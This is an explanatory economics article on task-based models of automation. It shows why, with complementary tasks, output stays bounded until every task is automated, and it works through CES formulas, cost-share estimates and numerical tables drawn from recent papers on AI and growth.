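# Why output stays bounded until the last task is automated: complementary tasks and the limits of partial automation

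## What does it mean to describe an economy as a set of tasks?

In economics, a task-based model describes production as a set of distinct pieces of work, called tasks, that firms must combine to produce anything. Either people or machines can do these tasks. Economists use these models to study automation, from the spinning jenny to artificial intelligence, because the models separate the work machines have taken over from the work people still do. Economists now also commonly use them to study what happens when machines do almost everything and people do the rest.

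*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) illustrates the idea with a smartphone. People or machines must design the phone, make its chip, battery, camera and screen, assemble it, check it, track stock, and advertise, ship and sell it. For assembly alone, a firm can choose among craft workers, less skilled workers, people working with computerized equipment, and robots. Older models had only a few broad inputs, such as skilled and unskilled labor, and new technology made one of them more productive in all its uses. In a task model, a better drill makes a worker more productive only at drilling. Automation means that machines, software or algorithms take over a particular task that workers used to perform.

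Economists can divide work into tasks coarsely or finely. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides it very finely. (It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can.) The US government's occupational database lists teaching economics as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh break it into recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech, decoding students' questions, reading their faces, grading and so on, and call these pieces "atomistic" tasks. They argue that the list of tasks never changes at that level. Prompt engineering is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also keeps the list fixed, but it treats tilling the soil as one task,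 with manual labor, the ox-drawn plow and the GPS-guided tractor as successive procedures for doing it.

With the list fixed, we can line the tasks up from 0 to 1 and define the automated share, β, as the fraction that machines do. People do the remaining 1−β. If β = 0.99, machines do 99 of every 100 tasks. β measures the share of tasks, which can differ from the share of jobs that machines have taken because most jobs combine many tasks. β can also differ from the cost share, which is the fraction of total spending that goes to a given group of tasks.

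In an automated task, people and machines are interchangeable. If k_i is the capital at work on task i (machines of every kind, including computers and software) and l_i is the labor, the amount of the task done is y_i = k_i + l_i. For a task that isn't automated, y_i = l_i. Capital and labor can be added this way only if one unit of each does the same amount of the task, and capital per worker, K/L, uses those units throughout.

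β measures the tasks that machines actually do, not all the tasks they could do. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm uses whichever input does the task more cheaply, so a machine that replaces an hour of human work for $30 goes unused while the hourly wage is $20 and comes into use once the wage passes $30.

### Combining tasks into output

The standard formula for turning quantities of tasks into total output is the CES aggregate, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

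Y = (∫ y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output and y_i is the quantity of task i. The integral sign, together with di, adds up the contributions of all tasks from i = 0 to i = 1. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The outer exponent reverses the inner one, so doubling the quantity of every task doubles output. Some authors multiply the whole expression by a general productivity term or give some tasks more weight than others.

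σ is the percentage by which buyers raise their relative use of a task when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in relative price raises relative use by only 0.5 percent, so the task's share of spending falls. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give food as an example. Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other, so people spent more of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods substitute well, so spending shifted toward factory goods as they became plentiful.

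Many papers, including Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, replace the exponent (σ−1)/σ with a single letter, ρ. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, a σ of 1 to ρ = 0, and a σ of 2 to ρ = 0.5. "σ below 1" and "ρ below 0" are the same condition.

We can see what σ does with just two tasks. Suppose half of the work is of one kind and half of another, in quantities y₁ and y₂. The formula then gives a type of average called a power mean, as Jones (2010) points out in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*. Changing σ changes which average it is.

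| Quantities of the two tasks | σ = 0 (the minimum) | σ = 0.5 (harmonic mean) | σ = 1 (geometric mean) | σ = 2 (mean of the square roots, squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 0 and 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The column for σ = 0 is Leontief production, in which output equals the quantity of the scarcer task and any surplus of the other adds nothing. Trammell and Korinek compare it to left and right shoes. The column for σ = 1 is Cobb-Douglas production, in which output is a product of the tasks, here √(y₁y₂). At σ = 2 the tasks are fairly good substitutes, and a large quantity of one produces a lot even without the other.

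The zeros in the bottom row come from the exponent (σ−1)/σ, which is negative for every σ between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.5, the formula is Y = 2/(1/y₁ + 1/y₂). As y₁ shrinks toward zero, 1/y₁ grows without limit, so output goes to zero no matter how large y₂ is. The same thing happens for every other σ in that range. At σ = 2 the exponent is positive, so a missing task adds zero to the sum and the other task still produces output.

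Every task is also essential in Cobb-Douglas production (σ = 1), since output is zero when either task is zero. But in the row above, going from 1 to 100 units of the second task multiplies output by ten at σ = 1, and a million units would multiply it by a thousand. At σ = 0.5, the same hundredfold increase does not quite double output. So having every task be essential does not by itself limit how much an abundance of other tasks can raise output, and the difference between σ = 1 and σ even slightly below 1 matters a great deal for what follows.

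Economists call tasks with σ below 1 gross complements, or just complements. When some are plentiful, the scarce ones become so much more valuable that spending shifts toward them. A scarce, essential task that holds down the total is a weak link. Jones takes the idea from the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 example was the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven when one cheap rubber seal failed. Jones adds that a manual on how to make socks is of little use to a factory that cannot import knitting machines, get thread or count on electricity.

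Papers scale the formula differently, which changes the limit on output. Jones and Tonetti illustrate weak links with a plain sum over separate tasks, so output cannot exceed the quantity of the scarcest task. The formula above averages over tasks, so output can somewhat exceed that quantity, as the values 1.6 and 1.98 in the table do. When tasks form a continuous line, a single point has no weight, so "a missing task" has to mean a missing slice of tasks, however thin.

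Assuming that tasks are complements makes it hard to model a growing list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti note that adding a new task to a set of complements could easily reduce output, since it adds one more thing that can run short. They therefore treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, instead let new tasks arrive continually, assume that producers willingly take up all of them, and find that σ must then be greater than 1. Anyone who thinks economic progress consists mainly of adding new kinds of work to the old ones has some reason to doubt that tasks are complements. Korinek and Suh would answer that the new kinds of work are old atomistic tasks in new combinations, which seems right for prompt engineering but is harder to verify in general.

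σ also differs from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes within an automated task but not across the economy, because they specialize in different tasks, a distinction central to Acemoglu and colleagues' framework. If β stays fixed, the economy-wide elasticity between capital and labor equals σ. If firms respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, capital replaces labor more readily than σ alone would suggest. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labor at no more than one, but that is only indirect evidence about σ.

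A task-based description of an economy also includes capital accumulation. Machines are products, so an economy can make more of them. Each year people consume part of output and invest the rest in new machines, while some of the old ones wear out. The capital stock grows by the difference between investment and wear. If output is 100, the saving rate is 20 percent, and a capital stock of 300 wears out at 5 percent a year, then investment is 20, wear is 15, and the stock grows to 305. Investment does not add workers in this way, and Aghion and colleagues hold their number fixed. As long as investment exceeds wear, capital per worker rises, and the tasks that only people can do become scarce.

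### Where the model comes from

The idea that slow-improving work can hold back a fast-improving economy is older than the task model. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into two sectors, one where output per hour of work grows steadily and one where it stays the same. Baumol put teaching in the second sector, along with an extreme example, a half-hour horn quintet that will always take two and a half hours of human labor to perform. Wages in the two sectors have to move roughly together, or workers would leave the one that lags. If productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise 2 percent a year, the cost of a manufactured good stays flat while the cost of a concert rises 2 percent a year indefinitely. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease.

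The outcome depends on how buyers react, and Baumol worked out two cases. If spending on the two sectors stays in constant proportion (σ = 1), the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's. If the two outputs have to stay in fixed proportion, as in Leontief production (σ = 0), workers must keep moving into the stagnant sector, and growth slows toward zero. In the second case, suppose the workforce starts out evenly split and productivity in the progressive sector grows 2 percent a year. Total output then never exceeds twice its starting level. Baumol's formula gives total growth of 1 percent at the start, about 0.5 percent after fifty years and 0.24 percent after a century, when 88 percent of workers are in the stagnant sector.

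In Baumol's model, a sector's productivity grows quickly or slowly depending on the kind of work it involves, and no work passes from people to machines. Nakamura and Zeira trace the first model in which work does pass to machines to David Champernowne in 1961. Later authors built on the version in Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which was meant to explain why incomes differ so much between countries. In his model, machines that save labor but require more capital are profitable only where wages are high enough, so productive countries adopt them and poorer ones do not, which widens the income gap.

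Aghion and colleagues simplify Zeira's model to a Cobb-Douglas form in which total output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where A is general productivity and α reflects the share and importance of the tasks that machines do. Output per worker grows at the rate g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1 percent, raising α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year. Automation should therefore have steadily raised both growth and capital's share of income, but in the United States, at least, both stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

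Other economists had already proposed a solution in which people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues proposed a different one in a paper circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. They kept Zeira's tasks but set σ below 1. Automating a task still raises capital's share of income, but as machines accumulate, automated goods now become so cheap that their share of total spending falls. These two effects can offset each other. The tasks that people still do play the role of Baumol's stagnant sector, but this sector can shrink as automation proceeds.

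Jones and Tonetti conclude that when σ is below 1, total output stays finite until machines can do every task, even if machines do an infinite amount of the tasks already automated.

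## Why does unlimited machine output leave total output finite?

Suppose a workshop has ten tasks and ten workers, one on each task, and each worker does one unit of work a day. Production is Leontief (σ = 0), so every finished product needs one unit of every task, and the workshop makes one product a day. Now suppose machines take over nine of the tasks and can do any amount of them for free. If the nine replaced workers leave, the remaining worker still does one unit of the tenth task a day, so the workshop still makes one product a day, no matter how many machines it has.

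If the nine workers move to the tenth task instead, ten people do ten units a day and output rises to ten, but no further. More machines for the other nine tasks only add unfinished parts. Making an eleventh product a day requires an eleventh worker or a machine that can do the tenth task.

Most of the tenfold gain also comes late. Suppose machines take over the tasks one at a time, and the ten workers divide their time equally among the tasks that remain. Once the first task is automated, ten workers cover nine tasks and output is 10/9, or about 1.1. Output reaches 2 after five tasks are automated, 5 after eight and 10 after nine. Automating the ninth task therefore raises output by 5, compared with 4 for the first eight together.

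Whole economies are less rigid than this workshop, since buyers and firms can shift somewhat between products. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how firms hand sequences of steps to AI. Each firm has Leontief production, but under some added assumptions about how effectively different firms use AI, the firms together behave like one economy with a CES formula. The formula's two inputs are the labor of managing AI and the rest of production, which don't correspond exactly to automated and human tasks, and the result doesn't determine the value of σ. But it does show that σ can be above zero for the economy even when production inside each firm is rigid.

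### The ceiling in the CES case

Suppose machines do a share β of the tasks, with K units of machine input in total, and L people do the rest. All tasks enter the formula in the same way, so firms do best by spreading machines evenly over the automated tasks and people evenly over the others. Each automated task gets K/β and each human task gets L/(1−β). (This requires enough machines that people can leave the automated tasks entirely, which is no problem when K is about to become infinite.) The CES aggregate becomes:

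Y = [β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The first term in the square brackets comes from machines and the second from people. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a larger K makes the first term smaller. As K grows without limit, the machine term goes to zero and only the human term remains. Collecting the powers of (1−β) in that term gives:

Output ceiling = L(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

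Infinite machine input makes the machine term disappear. The outer exponent is negative too, so the smaller sum inside the brackets means more output. At σ = 0.5, we can think of the sum as adding up time. If y_i units of task i get done in a day, one unit takes 1/y_i days. Unlimited machines reduce the time for the automated tasks to zero, but the human tasks still take time, so total output stays finite.

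With σ = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 1, for example, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.81/K + 0.01). Output is 10 when K is 9, 50 when K is 81, 91 when K is 810 and 99 when K is 8,100, and it stays below 100 however large K gets. Without machines, the same labor spread over all the tasks would produce 1, so the ceiling is 100 times that.

This derivation assumes that people whose tasks go to machines move to the tasks that remain. If they don't, labor per task stays at L instead of rising to L/(1−β). The same steps then give a smaller gain over the all-human economy:

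Gain without movement = (1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The two results differ by a factor of 1/(1−β), which is how much the labor on each remaining task rises when workers move to those tasks. In the workshop, that factor is ten and accounts for the whole gain.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) arrives at the first formula in different notation. It writes the gain as f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the fraction of tasks that nobody can cheaply automate, equal to 1−β. Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ, 1−ρ equals 1/σ, and the exponent equals 1/(σ−1), or −1/(1−σ). The paper also assumes that a fixed stock of inputs spreads out again over the remaining tasks. In its example, f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, and output rises a hundredfold, as in the numerical example above.

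Korinek and Suh show that as capital per worker goes to infinity, the wage approaches A(1−Φ)^(1/(σ−1)), where Φ is the automated share and A is general productivity. With A = 1, this is the output ceiling divided by the number of workers. The wage equals output per worker because machines become so abundant that their share of income falls to zero and labor receives all of it. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the same expression, written (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) with β as the automated share, multiplies labor and measures how much more effective a given number of people becomes as they concentrate on fewer tasks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also finds that potential output stays bounded as capital grows when tasks are complements.

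The table gives both ceilings as multiples of what the same people would produce without machines. "Stay" means labor per task is unchanged, and "move" means everyone works on the remaining tasks.

| Automated share β | σ = 0, stay | σ = 0, move | σ = 0.3, stay | σ = 0.3, move | σ = 0.5, stay | σ = 0.5, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
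| 99% | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 | 19 | 19,300 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Complementarity lowers the ceiling a lot, but if workers move to the tasks that aren't automated, the ceiling can't fall below 1/(1−β), its value at σ = 0. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that values of ρ below about −2, or σ below about one third, would block massive increases in output. But with 90 percent of tasks automated, their own formula still gives a 27-fold increase at σ = 0.3 and a tenfold increase at σ = 0.

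### Why the ceiling is always finite but has no upper limit

The ceiling also equals the number of workers divided by the human labor that each unit of output requires. When machines are unlimited, that requirement is (1−β)^(1/(1−σ)), or one hundredth of a worker in the example with β = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The requirement is above zero as long as people do any share of the tasks, so a fixed number of workers can produce only a finite amount of output.

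Automation can bring the requirement as close to zero as one likes, though, so it can raise the ceiling above any given level of output. At σ = 0.3, a ceiling of a thousand times the all-human level requires machines to do about 99.2 percent of tasks, and a ceiling of a million times requires about 99.994 percent. The higher the ceiling, the more machines an economy would need to get near it, so actual output could be far lower.

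The rise in the ceiling depends on the proportional fall in the human share of tasks. At σ = 0.3, each halving of that share multiplies the ceiling by 2.7. Going from 50 to 75 percent automation therefore has the same proportional effect as going from 98 to 99 percent, although the first step involves twenty-five times as many tasks. At β = 1 the human term in the brackets disappears, and output depends only on machines.

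### How much depends on workers moving

The table shows how much the ceiling on output depends on workers moving to the tasks that aren't automated. At 99 percent automation and σ = 0.3, unlimited machines raise output about sevenfold if workers stay where they are and about 720-fold if they all move to the remaining 1 percent of tasks.

Some of this movement can happen without anyone changing jobs. A worker who hands nine of ten tasks to software can spend the whole day on the tenth. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model this as a "focus" mechanism, in which workers shift their time to the remaining bottlenecks as other tasks are automated. Automating one task then changes the value of automating the others. They conclude that common indices of AI exposure, which add up risk task by task, overstate how much labor machines will displace when tasks are complements.

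Moving between occupations is harder. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A programmer couldn't start doing any of these jobs next week, but the ceiling formula assumes that every worker does every task equally well. If the nine newcomers in the workshop each do only half a unit a day at the tenth task, output is 5.5 instead of 10.

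The smaller gain therefore reasonably describes the first years after a sudden wave of automation. Over several decades, people retrain and new workers train for the jobs that exist, so the larger gain seems like the better guide. Jones and Tonetti use the smaller gain for the long run too. They consider a future in which machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the other 5 percent, and they calculate a gain of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is a factor of 3.6 with their σ of 0.3. If workers moved to the remaining 5 percent of tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ) and the gain would be a factor of 72. Jones and Tonetti use this larger exponent elsewhere in the paper, when they show how concentrating labor on fewer tasks makes it more productive.

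The same ambiguity affects the remark in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links are equally weighted tasks and σ is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 2.3 when the workers from those 17 tasks are left idle, and by a factor of 15 when they all move to the other three.

### Measuring by cost instead of by number of tasks

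Jones and Tonetti also derive the gain from the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks. Under competition, a group of tasks has a cost share equal to its term in the CES sum divided by the whole sum. Call this share s. If machines become infinitely productive at those tasks, their term goes to zero and the sum shrinks to 1−s of what it was. If nothing else changes, raising 1−s to the outer exponent gives the ratio of new output to old:

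Gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the formula without movement, with s in place of β. When the cost share s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s times σ/(1−σ), which is about s when σ = 0.5.

Their first application is software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. (The publishing industries, which include software, were slightly less than 1.7 percent in 2021.) If everything software now does became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make us just 2 percent richer, which implicitly uses σ = 0.5.

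The second application is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. About two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so its share of GDP, s, is one third. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19 (they print 1.18). Machines that were infinitely productive at cognitive work would therefore make the economy about 19 percent larger.

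The next table shows how these results change with σ and adds a case in which the automated tasks account for half of all costs.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (one third of costs) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all costs | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The table shows 19 percent twice. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports that in that journal's version of Jones's essay, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up 50 percent of economic inputs, and raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, which is also the elasticity given in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic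 Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones's work. Jones therefore seems to have raised the cost share of cognitive work and lowered σ, two changes that happen to cancel.

Bayesian Investor objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. This objection concerns how long β will stay below 1 and doesn't change the calculation for a fixed set of automated tasks.

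The assumption that nothing else changes matters much more for cognitive work than for software. Machines already do the tasks in the software example, so there are no workers to move. Automating all cognitive work would free half of the economy's labor. If all of these people moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, with the machines on other tasks unchanged, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. That is still small for an infinite improvement in a third of the economy.

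The software example covers only tasks that software does today. If AI makes software so cheap and capable that firms use it for tasks people now do, the relevant cost share includes those tasks too. The 2 percent figure therefore applies to perfecting existing software, and is a poor guide to the effect of AI that can write any software.

### Why the two measures give such different impressions

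The same model can produce a hundredfold increase in output or a 19 percent increase, depending on its assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that 90 percent of tasks are automated, that σ = 0.5, and that workers move to the remaining tasks, which gives a factor of 100. Lowering σ to 0.3 reduces the factor to 27. Keeping workers in their original tasks reduces it further to 2.7, and lowering the share of the economy that machines take over from 90 percent to one third brings it to 1.19. The assumption about workers accounts for the largest single reduction, a factor of ten.

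The remaining difference is the starting point. The ceiling formula compares the limit with an economy in which people do everything, while the cost-share formula compares it with the current economy. The two formulas give increasingly different results as machines accumulate and the cost share of automated tasks shrinks.

In the earlier example with β = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, machines do 90 percent of the tasks throughout:

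| Machines per worker | Output per worker | Cost share of automated tasks | Gain still available from unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 10-fold |
| 81 | 50 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 810 | 91 | 9% | 1.1-fold |

The ceiling is 100 in every row. In the last row, the automated sector's share of costs is only 9 percent, and improving it further would hardly matter. That small share doesn't measure the gain from automating those tasks in the first place, which had already raised output from 1 to 91.

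Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in the US private business sector in 2023, while capital received 42 percent of income. With that income share (s = 0.42) and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3, their formula implies that making every existing machine infinitely productive at its current tasks would raise output by about 26 percent. Most of the potential gain from further progress must therefore come from automating the other 19 percent of tasks, which account for 58 percent of costs.

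Cost shares also depend on the order in which machines take over tasks. Suppose three groups of tasks each account for a third of costs today, σ is 0.3 and workers stay in their current tasks. Making the first group free and unlimited raises output by 19 percent. The other two groups then each account for half of costs, so automating the second raises output by another 35 percent. The third group then accounts for all costs, and the formula gives no finite limit for automating it. So we can use a group's cost share today to estimate the gain from automating that group next, but this estimate can be far too low if the group is automated last.

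Costs are much easier to observe than the number of automated tasks. National accounts record what an industry sells and what it pays its workers. The number of tasks depends on how someone draws up the list, and splitting one automated task into five raises β even though production hasn't changed. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information about which values of f are plausible. Jones and Tonetti note that earlier results depend on a fraction of tasks that is hard to observe. To estimate it, they asked a language model to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over, and when.

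But cost data don't show which tasks AI will be able to do, and the assumption that half of labor income pays for cognitive work is a round number chosen for illustration. Others try to identify these tasks by classifying them. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, an online discussion of a forecast by Barnett, the forecast used the language model GPT-4o to find tasks that people can do remotely, about 34 percent, and assumed that these are largely the tasks AI can automate. With an elasticity of 0.5, it predicted a 1.5- to 3-fold rise in output. This roughly matches the formulas above, which for a third of tasks give 1.5-fold without movement and 2.3-fold with it.

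### What changes when σ is 1

With Cobb-Douglas production (σ = 1), as in the simplified version of Zeira's model, output is:

Y = (K/β)^β · (L/(1−β))^(1−β)

K now multiplies the rest of the expression and has a positive exponent, β. Every tenfold increase in machines therefore multiplies output by 10^β, so output has no ceiling. The cost-share formula gives the same result, since its exponent σ/(1−σ) becomes infinite as σ approaches 1. Jones and Tonetti point out that infinite productivity at even one task would then make output infinite, and they take this as a reason to think that σ must be below 1.

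That argument is less decisive than it looks, because output approaches infinity extremely slowly when the group of tasks is small. If software has a cost share of 2 percent and σ is 1, a millionfold increase in software raises output by only 32 percent, and doubling output would take roughly a million-billion-fold increase. If σ is 0.5, the same millionfold increase raises output by 2 percent, and further increases add almost nothing. But we can't rule out σ = 1 just because a huge increase in computing power has not made us fantastically rich.

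Output need not stay bounded when a large group of tasks is automated. The optimistic case in *Comment on Barnett 2025* assumes an elasticity of substitution of 10, and a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce raises output 300-fold. Remote work replaces most other work in that case, and a further thousandfold increase would raise output by about another factor of a thousand.

A σ slightly below 1 still produces a ceiling, but it can be too high to matter in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor that range from 0.45 to 0.87 and use them as a guide to σ. If 90 percent of tasks are automated and workers move to the rest, the ceiling is 66 times the all-human level at σ = 0.45 and about 49 million times at σ = 0.87. Because firms also automate more when wages rise, Jones and Tonetti regard such estimates as upper bounds on σ, which is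 part of why they choose 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that assuming infinite machine input exaggerates the gains when σ is close to 1 or few tasks remain. If AI added only nine times the existing input on each automated task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

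## How large is the gap between 99 and 100 percent automation?

The size of the gap depends on how many machines the economy has. With unlimited machines, output would be finite at 99 percent automation and infinite at 100 percent. With ten units of machine input per worker, output would be the same at both levels. With a million units per worker and σ = 0.5, the fully automated economy would produce about a hundred times as much as the 99 percent automated one.

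### When further automation adds nothing

Take an economy with ten units of machine input and one unit of labor (K = 10, L = 1), in which machines can do 99 percent of tasks. If everyone worked on the remaining 1 percent, each of those tasks would get 1/0.01 = 100 units of labor, while each automated task would get only 10/0.99, or about 10 units of machine input. The shortage of input to the automated tasks would then limit output. Output would rise if most people moved to tasks that machines can also do, and it is highest when every task gets 11 units. At that point, 11 percent of the workforce does the tasks that need people, and the other 89 percent works alongside machines.

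Suppose engineers now build machines that can do the last 1 percent of tasks. The economy still has 10 units of machine input and 1 unit of labor to spread over the same tasks, so each task still gets 11 units and output stays the same.

Korinek and Suh derive the general rule by comparing machine input per automated task, K/β, with labor per human task, L/(1−β). These are equal at the threshold:

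β = K/(K+L)

Below the threshold, labor is scarce. People do only the tasks that machines can't do, and the CES formula from the previous section gives total output. Above the threshold, people also work on automated tasks, every task gets K + L units, and output is:

Y = A(K + L)

Here A is general productivity. Since β doesn't appear in this formula, automating more tasks adds nothing until the economy has more machines.

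In this comparison, β has to mean the share of tasks that machines can do. Below the threshold, this is also the share they do, but above it, people do some of the work that machines could do.

The threshold is 50 percent with one unit of machine input per worker, 91 percent with ten, 99 percent with 99, and 99.9 percent with 999. It doesn't depend on σ, because every task gets the same amount of input at the threshold, and how well one task can make up for another doesn't matter when none is scarcer than the rest. Korinek and Suh point out that people and machines therefore become interchangeable at the margin even when the tasks are strong complements.

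In one example, K equals L, and full automation doubles output compared with no automation. The economy gets all of that gain once machines can do half the tasks. In another, K is ten times L, and full automation raises output elevenfold. That gain is complete once machines can do 91 percent of the tasks.

The gains also shrink before the threshold. With K = 10 and σ = 0.5, output is 1 with no automation, 3.6 at 50 percent, 9.6 at 80 percent, 10.99 at 90 percent and 11 from 91 percent onward. Automating a task replaces its labor with machine input, so the gain depends on how far machine input per task exceeds labor per task. As automation spreads, machine input is divided among more tasks and labor among fewer, so the difference shrinks to zero.

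Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, reaches a similar result with a different model. A piece of work has two complementary parts. Machines can do only the first part in one case and both parts in the other. When machines are few, people work on both parts. As machines accumulate, people leave the first part to them and specialize in the second. Up to this point, output is the same in both cases. The ability to automate everything raises output only once machines are plentiful enough to be worth using on the second part.

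Growiec assumes that machines are relatively better at the first part than the second. His model therefore has an intermediate stage in which labor is already scarce but machines still aren't worth using on the second part. This stage disappears if machines are equally suited to both parts. The last tasks to be automated are probably ones that machines do relatively badly, so the gap between partial and full automation may open later than Korinek and Suh's threshold suggests.

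### Comparing the two economies

The next table compares output at 99 and 100 percent automation, with σ = 0.5, L = 1 and A = 1. At 99 percent, output is K + 1 for K up to 99 and 1/(0.9801/K + 0.0001) for larger K. At 100 percent, output is K + 1 for every K.

| Machines per worker | Output at 99% | Output at 100% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 926 | 1,001 | 1.08 |
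| 10,000 | 5,050 | 10,001 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,903 | 1,000,001 | 101 |

At 99 percent automation, increasing machines per worker from 10,000 to 1,000,000 slightly less than doubles output, because output is approaching its ceiling of 10,000. At 100 percent, the same increase raises output a hundredfold. When machines are very plentiful, the ratio of output at 100 percent automation to output at 99 percent is roughly one plus the number of machines per worker divided by the ceiling.

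The value of σ doesn't affect where the gap opens, but it strongly affects how fast it widens. This table shows the factor by which going from 99 to 100 percent automation raises output:

| Machines per worker | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 14 | 1.98 | 1.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,390 | 101 | 1.4 |

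With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, full automation would double output at about 1,300 machines per worker. With σ = 0.5, doubling output would take about 10,200 machines per worker.

These numbers are large compared with what economies have now. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. They concluded that human-level AI software running on that hardware would not come close to raising the input to automated tasks. By October 2026, Epoch AI had written that the AI computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers. That is still only about one agent per worker, although an agent may do much more or much less in a day than a person. K also includes every other kind of machine.

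With Jones and Tonetti's estimates for 2023, in which machines do 81 percent of tasks, capital receives 42 percent of income and σ is 0.3, Korinek and Suh's formula implies about nine units of machine input per worker. The threshold is then about 90 percent. With the same stock of machines, reaching it would raise output by about a fifth, and automating the remaining tasks would add nothing. The difference between 99 and 100 percent would begin to matter only after machine input per worker had grown about elevenfold. This calculation is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because it assumes that machines are equally good at every automated task, which Jones and Tonetti don't assume.

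Elevenfold growth could come quickly in some kinds of work. Better or cheaper machines count as more machine input, and Epoch AI also reported in 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If that rate continued and spending on AI stayed constant, going from one AI worker per person to 10,000 would take less than four years. But robots, vehicles and factories don't get cheaper nearly that fast. If only cognitive machine input grew at this rate, the automated physical tasks would become scarce long before K in the formula reached 10,000.

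Even with an enormous number of machines, very little of the gain depends on the final task. With a million machines per worker and σ = 0.5, output rises as follows:

| Automated share | Output |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9,903 |
| 99.9% | 500,500 |
| 99.99% | 990,295 |
| 99.999% | 999,920 |
| 100% | 1,000,001 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 percent automation provides about half of the total gain, and going from 99.99 to 100 percent provides about 1 percent of it.

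### Why the order of limits matters

For any finite number of machines, output is a continuous function of the automated share. It is flat above the threshold K/(K+L), which is always below 1. With a million machines per worker, automating the last millionth of the tasks adds nothing.

Suppose we instead fix the automated share and let the number of machines go to infinity first. Output then approaches the ceiling, which is finite for every share below 100 percent and disappears at exactly 100 percent.

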